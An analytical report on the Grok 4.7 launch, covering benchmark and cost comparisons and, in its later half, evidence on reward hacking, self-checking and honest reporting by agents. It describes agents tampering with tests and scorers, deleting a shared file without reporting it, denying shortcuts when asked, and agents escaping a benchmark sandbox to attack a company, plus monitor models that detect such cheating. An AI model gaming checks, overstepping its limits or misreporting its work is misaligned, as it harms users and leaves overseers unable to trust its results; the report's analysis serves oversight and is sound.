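The card gives Grok 4.6's scores at both settings on three other tests as well.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 at high | Grok 4.6 at xhigh | Gain from effort |
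|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench | 53.0% | 60.0% | 7.0 points |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.9% | 67.0% | 1.1 points |
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9% | 70.8% | 0.9 points |
| CADBench (computer-aided design) | 87.8% | 88.4% | 0.6 points |

Extra effort explains most of the advertised gain on EEBench, but it added only about a point on the other tests. If it helps as little on CursorBench 4.0 as on version 3.2, about 5 of the 5.9 points gained on version 4.0 come from the new model. Extra effort could help more on version 4.0, because longer tasks give a model more chances to benefit from thinking. On Terminal-Bench, even an effort effect as large as EEBench's would leave a gain of more than 10 points.

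DeepSWE provides the fairest comparison in the announcement, since both models ran at high effort. Grok 4.7 scored 71.0%, compared with 65.2% for Grok 4.6. The August card reported 65.9% for Grok 4.6 on the same version at the same effort, so the gain is between 5 and 6 points. Grok 4.7 at high effort also scored 4 points more than Grok 4.6 did at xhigh, which lets the model think more.

The two models may do different amounts of work even at the same setting. SpaceXAI defines "high" for each model, and Grok 4.7 could think longer at that setting than Grok 4.6. The cost figures below suggest that it does more work of some kind.

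### Why old and new scores do not match

Several of Grok 4.6's scores changed between August and September, even though the model was the same. At high effort, its CursorBench score fell from 69.9% on version 3.2 of the benchmark to 40.4% on version 4.0. Comparing Grok 4.7's 46.3% with the older score would wrongly suggest that the new model is far worse.

Scores can't be reliably converted between benchmark versions, because a new version can affect models differently. Between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, Grok 4.6's score fell from 26.0% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 34.6% to 37.3%. Version 4.0 changed the tasks, the time limits and the tests that judge the results, and any of these changes could favor one model over another.

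Elo ratings also have no natural zero. Artificial Analysis fixes one model's rating and places the rest relative to it. In GDPval-AA v2.1, its current version of GDPval, it sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Changing that reference point shifts every rating, even if no model has changed. Grok 4.6 had 1,753 points on GDPval in August and 1,605 in the September announcement. Its AA-Briefcase rating went from 1,577 to 1,546 after Artificial Analysis changed how it fits the ratings. Only the gap between two models on the same version of a benchmark is informative.

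Cursor acknowledges on its CursorBench 3.2 page that some data used to train a model, apparently Grok 4.5, could have affected the model's score by an unknown amount. Cursor removed the data for later models.

### Tokens, time and cost per task

SpaceXAI charges the same token prices for Grok 4.7 as for Grok 4.6, but Grok 4.7 uses more tokens. The best independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, which runs models on a set of tests called the Intelligence Index and records the average cost per task.

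*Grok 4.7: Same Price as Grok 4.6, Higher Cost per Task* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports these costs for both models. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) gives the number of output tokens.

| Model | Effort | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | high | 36,000 | $1.86 |
| Grok 4.7 | high | Not reported | About $2.73 |
| Grok 4.7 | xhigh | 81,000 | $3.74 |

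The $2.73 figure follows from Digital Matters' report that Grok 4.7 costs about 47% more than Grok 4.6 at the same setting. Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison page, *Grok 4.6 (high)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, confirms both numbers for Grok 4.6.

Output more than doubled, but only when Grok 4.7 ran at the higher effort setting, xhigh. The cost per task also doubled, rising by $1.88. About 87 cents of the increase came from switching to Grok 4.7 at the same effort, and the other $1.01 came from raising the effort to xhigh. A developer who keeps the default setting, high, will pay about 50% more per task than with Grok 4.6.

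Grok 4.7 probably takes longer per task too. Artificial Analysis estimates running time by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's output speed. By this estimate, Grok 4.6 took about 11 minutes per task at high effort, at 53 tokens per second. At that speed, Grok 4.7's 81,000 tokens would take about 25 minutes. Artificial Analysis has since measured Grok 4.6 at 78 tokens per second, and if Grok 4.7 runs equally fast, it would take about 17 minutes.

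#### Why the same prices lead to a higher bill

Franzen (2026), in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, explains that a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many more reasoning tokens to finish a task. Here, the additional 45,000 output tokens, at $6 per million, account for only 27 cents of the $1.88 in extra cost.

Most of the rest must come from input, because the harness resends the accumulated text at every step. When Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 at xhigh on a later version of the index, the model used 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens, a ratio of about 57 to 1. SpaceXAI charges a reduced price of $0.50 per million tokens for cached input, which is text its servers have recently processed. Even if all the input had been cached, it would have cost nearly five times as much as the output.

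Longer runs are especially expensive because they have more steps and the model reads more text at each one. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and all reading is billed at the cached price. Over 50 steps, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens, which costs $1.25. Over 100 steps, it reads about 10 million, which costs $5, or four times as much for twice as many steps.

SpaceXAI also doubles all its rates when the text sent to the model exceeds 200,000 tokens, which happens after 100 steps in this example. Continuing to 150 steps would add 12.5 million tokens at $1 per million and bring the total to $17.50, so a run 50% longer would cost 3.5 times as much. Summarising earlier text can keep an agent below the threshold.

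If none of the text is cached, the higher rate also raises the input cost of one step with a full 500,000-token context window from $1 at the list price to $2.

#### Two costs for CursorBench

Grok 4.7 cost an average of $10.19 per task on CursorBench 4.1, according to Cursor. An unconfirmed figure for CursorBench 4.0 is $4.69, less than half as much. The score on 4.0 was also slightly lower, at 46.3% compared with 48.6%.

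Longer runs on version 4.1 could explain the difference. If reading costs grow with the square of the number of steps, as in the example above, an increase from about 75 steps to the 110 that Cursor reports for version 4.1 would be enough. Cursor has added problems between versions before, in areas such as code review and advanced tool use.

Cursor could also have changed how it calculates cost. It multiplies the tokens each model used by that model's published prices, with separate rates for new and cached input. It has revised some other models' results to reflect new prices or to include the cost of storing text in the cache. A similar correction could have changed Grok 4.7's cost even if the model worked the same way. In either case, the two figures do not show that Grok 4.7 became less efficient.

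The earlier estimate of 44,000 input tokens per step assumed no caching. If all the input came from the cache, the same money would pay for about 175,000 tokens per step. The true average is probably between these figures.

#### The cost of a successful result

Buyers usually care more about the cost of a correct result than the cost of an attempt. If the CursorBench score is the share of tasks solved, Grok 4.7 cost about $21 per correct solution on version 4.1 ($10.19 divided by 0.486).

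Cross applies the same reasoning to legal work. From a success rate of 19.6%, he estimates that a team would need five attempts at 81,000 tokens each to get one successful document. The token figure comes from different tests, so it may not apply to legal tasks. The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The model may well repeat an error in interpreting a contract, in which case more attempts would help less than Cross assumes. The team would also have to check the five documents to find the successful one.

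#### Costs also depend on the test

Artificial Analysis changes its index often enough that costs from different months are not comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per task and scored 61. On version 4.3 of the index, the same model cost $1.86 at high effort. On version 5.0.2, it cost $4.68 at xhigh effort and scored 31.

Part of the increase came from harder tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September that it was adding AA-Briefcase and a test of long documents to the index, and removing a set of science questions that models had largely mastered. Grok 4.6 at xhigh cost $4.68 on the newest version of the index, while Grok 4.7 cost $3.74 on an older and probably easier version, so these figures do not show that Grok 4.6 costs more.

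### Grok 4.7 among its rivals

By December 2026, Grok 4.7 was a relatively cheap model that no longer ranked near the top for long office work. Musk had predicted in August that it would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). At launch it did not, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in August, scored higher on DeepSWE and HealthBench Professional. Grok 4.7 did beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, EEBench and the Harvey legal test, at a fifth of its input price. It trailed Fable 5.1 on the other five tests, most clearly on Terminal-Bench, where Fable scored 57.9%. Newer models have since moved further ahead. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard ranked Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 first with 1,811 points, and Grok 4.7 was not in the top 15. Sonnet 5.5 would be expected to beat Grok 4.7 in more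 than 70% of comparisons. Grok's heavy token use also reduces the advantage of its low token prices. It wrote 81,000 tokens per Intelligence Index task, while Cross reports only 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting.

### What the results reveal about longer work

Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, CursorBench and AA-Briefcase all involve tasks with many steps, so they are the most relevant to SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.7 works longer. It scored higher than Grok 4.6 on all four, with the largest gain on Terminal-Bench. The DeepSWE result is the clearest evidence that the model itself improved.

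AA-Briefcase tests sustained work less than SpaceXAI's "multi-week" label suggests. According to Artificial Analysis, it is the fictional business project that spans weeks. The model completes each of the 91 tasks in a separate run, without its own earlier work, and later tasks may start from standard files that every model receives. A model can use up to 500 turns per task, but Grok 4.6 averaged about 53 and Opus 5 about 103.

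In August, Artificial Analysis treated Grok 4.6's low number of turns as a strength because the model got good results with less reading. A higher number for Grok 4.7 would confirm that it works longer, as measured in turns. Whether the extra turns were useful would depend on how much the score rose.

None of the published results separates short tasks from long ones, so Grok 4.7's higher average scores could come from equal improvement on tasks of 10 steps and 200 steps. Results grouped by task length would show whether it has improved at long work in particular or at programming and office work in general.

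AA-Briefcase could also help show whether Grok 4.7 gives up too early, the fault that reportedly delayed its release. Artificial Analysis gives the agent a tool for abandoning tasks it considers impossible and instructs it not to use the tool merely because a task is difficult. Comparing how often Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 abandon the same tasks would be a simple test of persistence.

### What the results reveal about self-checking

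No published score isolates self-checking, since a better first draft can raise a score just as a better review can.

The closest independent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. Cross reports that Grok 4.7's hallucination rate was 29% and Grok 4.6's was 34%. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 47% and 48% respectively. Cross does not say whether the two models ran at the same effort.

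Grok 4.7's hallucination rate of 29% is the share of wrong answers among the 53% of questions that it did not get right, which include those it declined to answer. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 15% of all the questions, compared with about 18% for Grok 4.6. Cross misreads the 29% as meaning that the model produces false information nearly one time in three.

Grok 4.7 seems slightly better than Grok 4.6 at recognising when it does not know a fact. That would help an agent decide when to look something up, but finding errors in work it has already done is a different ability. A model might correctly admit that it does not know when a law took effect and still miss a contradiction in its own memo.

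Artificial Analysis's own version of the Harvey legal test comes closer to measuring an agent's final review. A document receives no credit if it contains a serious claim that the client's files do not support, even if it meets every other criterion. An agent could catch many such claims by checking its finished document against the files. But a better first draft would also contain fewer of them, so the test would need to score each document before and after the review to measure how much the review helped.

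## Whether self-checking allows less human supervision

A model that reliably checked its own work would need less supervision. SpaceXAI does not spell out this argument in its launch announcement, but a user who leaves Grok 4.7 alone for hours is relying on something like it:

1. The agent keeps to the user's goal over a long run.
2. It checks its work.
3. Its checks catch most serious errors.
4. It reports truthfully what it did and what it found.
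5. So a person can review less.

The argument works only if all four premises hold together. An agent could report honestly on a task it had misunderstood, or find a fault and leave it out of its summary. If each premise held independently in 90% of runs, all four would hold in about 66%.

It also matters which kind of review a person gives up. People can approve an agent's actions in advance, watch it work or inspect the result. The agent's final review can replace only part of the inspection, and it can't replace approval or watching because it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a file or sending an email.

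### The case for reviewing less

Suppose a job would take a programmer six hours. With an agent, the programmer spends 15 minutes writing the request and 90 minutes reviewing the result, which saves four and a quarter hours if the work is right. If the agent's own checks are good enough to cut the review to 20 minutes, the programmer saves another 70 minutes.

The shorter review will miss more faults. If it misses one in an extra 10% of jobs, it is still worthwhile as long as the average missed fault causes less than 700 minutes of extra work (70 divided by 0.10). A misaligned button on the shop's website creates far less work than that, while a billing fault that charges thousands of customers twice creates far more.

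Reducing human review is easiest to justify when an external check has already screened the work. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card describes a five-hour run in which measurements narrowed 297 candidate changes to seven. If an engineer needed ten minutes per change, reviewing all 297 would take almost 50 hours, while reviewing the seven would take 70 minutes.

Human review can also miss mistakes. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and language models can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Someone who has to read every change an agent makes will probably be skimming by the end of the day. Reviewing fewer routine jobs would leave more attention for jobs where a mistake would be serious.

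These are good reasons to delegate work but weaker evidence about self-checking, because the five-hour run relied on external measurements. The agent's own checking matters most when no such measurement exists, as with a legal memo.

### How often Grok 4.7 cheated

The best evidence on whether Grok 4.7 keeps to the user's goal is a reward-hacking test that Gray Swan, an AI security company, published on 1 December 2026. The test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs, the second-worst result among 20 models.

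| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

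*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios set in 11 environments and ran each variant of a scenario five times. Gray Swan counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

In one example, a user asked an agent to free up space in a build cache shared by several teams. A build cache stores files so that programmers don't have to compile the same code again. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It had done what the request literally asked for, so a final review of only the free space would not have revealed a problem.

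Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a test. It also includes crossing a boundary, which an agent can do without gaining any points. The press reports do not break down Grok 4.7's 50.9% by kind of behaviour.

#### What the 50.9% means

The score is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model could score about 50% by cheating every time in half of the scenarios and never in the others, or by cheating in about half of the runs in every scenario. A user could avoid the first problem by not giving the model certain tasks, but the second would be much harder to plan for. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, which should help users tell which pattern a model follows.

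With only 25 scenarios, the results are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7's interval would be widest under the all-or-nothing pattern, with a standard error of about 10 points and a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 71%. Grok 4.7 therefore almost certainly cheats more than the newest Claude models on tasks like these, but chance could explain why its rate is 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

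Grok 4.7 probably cheats on less than half of everyday tasks, because Gray Swan presumably wrote scenarios in which cheating was possible and tempting, and many real tasks offer no useful shortcut. If one task in 20 offered one and Grok 4.7 took it half the time, it would cheat on 2.5% of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its own rate, would cheat on 0.04%.

Neither the tracker's overview nor the press coverage gives the reasoning effort or harness that Gray Swan used for Grok 4.7, and both could affect the results. A harness that requires approval to delete shared files would have prevented the damage in the cache example, whatever the model tried to do.

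Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also stops outsiders from judging whether each behaviour should have counted as cheating. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says TechCrunch asked SpaceXAI and other companies for comment, but it includes no reply from SpaceXAI.

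#### Whether Grok 4.6 was better or worse

The overview and the press reports give no score for Grok 4.6, so they cannot show whether the new training made cheating more or less common. Longer reinforcement learning could have made it worse by giving the model more chances to find tricks that earn points. But developers can reduce cheating between releases, as Anthropic seems to have done between Opus 5 (14.1%) and Opus 5.5 (4.1%).

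The Grok 4.6 card contains one weak clue about whether the model benefits from shortcuts. SpaceXAI says the scoring of SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, is designed to resist reward hacking and shortcuts. Grok 4.6 came sixth of eight models on it, but third of nine on both APEX-SWE and FrontierCode. This could be because the model benefits from shortcuts on the other benchmarks, but it seems at least as likely that it struggles with very long tasks.

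### Why a gamed test can pass the agent's own review

A model that learned to game tests in training may do the same when it works for a user. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to get the failing price tests to pass, and the agent changes the tests instead of the price function. When the agent runs the tests again in its final review, they pass. Repeating the review would not reveal the problem, because it relies on the tests that the agent changed.

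A more thoughtful review would check whether the change did what the owner wanted. But the agent would be reviewing its own recent decision, which it may have convinced itself was reasonable. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models, none from SpaceXAI, on multi-step tasks with built-in opportunities for shortcuts. In 72% of the cheating cases, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, this suggests that models often see their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A reviewer that shared this view would approve the exploits.

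An agent can also skip the checking, which was one of the shortcuts available in Thaman's tasks. This weakens the assumption that the agent checks its work.

Self-checking can also make the remaining faults harder to find. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, 30 contain honest mistakes and another 10 contain shortcuts. The agent's review finds and repairs 60% of the mistakes but only 10% of the shortcuts. The number of faulty jobs falls from 40 to 21, but the share of them with shortcuts rises from 25% to 43%. Shortcuts are also the faults most likely to come with passing tests and a confident summary, so a person who reviews less because the obvious mistakes are gone will tend to miss them.

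#### Harder tasks and the temptation to cheat

Thaman's most important finding for Grok 4.7 is that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The paper suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution.

This creates a risk for any model trained to persist. An agent that cannot solve a task can keep trying, admit failure or produce something that only looks like a solution. SpaceXAI reportedly had to correct an earlier tendency to give up too soon. The correction may have taught Grok 4.7 to keep trying, which would help users, or to avoid admitting failure, which could give them more work that only looks finished. The company has published nothing that shows which happened.

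A low score on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. Faisal recounts that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, partly to find ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. OpenAI's newer models now have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test.

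#### Removing the opportunity

Users and developers can reduce cheating without changing the model. In Thaman's experiments, simple changes that closed off the shortcuts lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed just as many tasks as before, so they had not needed the shortcuts.

For the shop, this could mean letting the agent read the existing tests but not edit them, and having the harness run them. The owner would then not have to trust the agent to leave the tests alone or report their results accurately. Someone would still have to notice cases the tests don't cover.

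Instructions may also help. Efroni built exploits into terminal tasks so that software could detect their use automatically, then studied whether warnings in the prompt reduced cheating. But it is hard to warn a model about an exploit that nobody has thought of yet.

### Whether a second model can do the reviewing

If an agent cannot reliably catch its own cheating, another model might. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. These results are the best evidence for handing part of the review to another model.

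The results are much worse for long runs. Meta's HackBench test uses 169 records of AI agents doing research, and the reviewing model has to identify which command in a record is cheating. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the median record is more than a million characters long. The records contain 264 commands on average, and typically just one is cheating.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest F1 score, 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of cheating commands that a reviewer finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. If the two shares were equal, Opus 5 would miss about 35% of the cheating, and about 35% of its accusations would be false. Meta's own Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and every other model scored below 53.

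HackBench's task is harder than most users need, since knowing that something in a run was wrong may be enough to decide whether to trust the result, even without knowing which command caused it. Researchers also inserted the cheating in 128 of the 169 records, and it may be easier or harder to spot than real cheating. Still, Grok 4.7's long runs are more like these records than like EvilGenie's short programming problems, so a second model's approval should count for less as a run gets longer.

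### Whether the agent reports truthfully

A user who reads only the agent's summary depends on the agent's honesty. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. It is therefore worth asking an agent whether it took shortcuts, but a denial is weak evidence that it took none.

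SpaceXAI measured honesty in Grok 4.6 in three ways, and the model did slightly worse than Grok 4.5 on each. Lower figures are better.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK-Rectified | Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer to agree with a confident user | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Factuality | Making unsupported or invented claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |

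MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) defines lying as knowingly making false statements that are meant to be taken as true. The "rectified" version does not count answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. On this test, Grok 4.6 lied about once in 53 answers, and Grok 4.5 about once in 149. Both models' sycophancy rates are so close to zero that the sycophancy test may be too easy to separate them.

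None of these tests covers unattended action. They examine a model's answers to questions, not an agent's reports on work it has done. An agent could also pass MASK and still give a misleading report. If it considers its shortcut a legitimate solution, it isn't knowingly lying when it calls the task finished, so a model that rarely lies could still cheat often.

A more relevant evaluation would compare an agent's final summary with the harness's record of the run. If the agent reports that all the tests passed, the record shows whether it ran them, what they returned and whether it edited them first. SpaceXAI could automate much of this comparison.

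SpaceXAI's launch announcement for Grok 4.7 gives no results for honesty or sycophancy. It describes new safeguards that let through 3.3% of risky requests on the company's own cybersecurity test, but these are meant to stop the model from helping people do harm, not to make it do legitimate work honestly.

### The company's own limits on autonomous use

According to SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card, the model is not intended for "autonomous high-stakes decision-making" in areas such as medicine, law, finance and safety-critical systems unless people oversee it and experts validate the results.

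The warning appears to be standard text rather than a response to anything SpaceXAI found in Grok 4.6, since xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) had nearly the same wording in April. The launch announcement for Grok 4.7 does not repeat the warning, but nothing there suggests that the company has lifted the restriction, and it would probably have announced such a change.

The announcement advertises higher scores on legal work and clinical questions, two of the fields covered by the warning. This is consistent with the warning if a lawyer or doctor reviews the model's output, but a buyer who sees only the scores could easily miss that condition. On the legal test, most of Grok 4.7's documents still fail at least one criterion.

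### What to delegate

How much to delegate to Grok 4.7 should depend on how good the external check is and how much harm an undetected error would do. A good check covers the behaviour the user wants, runs outside the agent's control and uses tests the agent cannot change.

| External check | Errors are cheap to undo | Errors are expensive or permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Delegate the whole task and review a sample of results | Delegate the work, but have a person approve it before it takes effect |
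| Partial | Delegate the work and review what the check doesn't cover | Review everything and require approval for risky actions |
| Weak or none | Use the result as a draft and read it in full | Use the agent for research and preparation, and leave the decision to an expert |

The price function belongs in the top left if it has good tests that the agent can't edit and if the shop can easily restore the old version. Changes to the live billing system belong on the right even with excellent tests, because some customers could lose money before anyone noticed a fault. A legal memo that a client will use to decide on a purchase belongs in the bottom right, because no external check can confirm its conclusions.

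User reports give a rough idea of how much harm errors do. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. About 79% involved no damage or a recoverable loss, 17.1% involved harm that took real effort to recover from, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. The agent was overeager in 43.4% of the complaints and did something destructive in 17.2%.

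Nobody verified these reports, and they do not show how often agents fail. Cheating makes up 6.0% of them but is probably underrepresented, because users can only report what they notice. Still, the rarer serious cases are a reason to limit what an agent can delete, spend or send, however well it checks its work.

Users can also check with fairly little work whether Gray Swan's result applies to their own tasks. If Grok 4.7 cheated on half of them, thoroughly reviewing five randomly chosen results would give a 97% chance of finding at least one case. If it cheated on 2.5%, a 95% chance would require reviewing about 118 results. A few clean reviews can therefore rule out very frequent cheating, but they don't justify leaving the agent unsupervised on work where a single undetected case would do serious damage.
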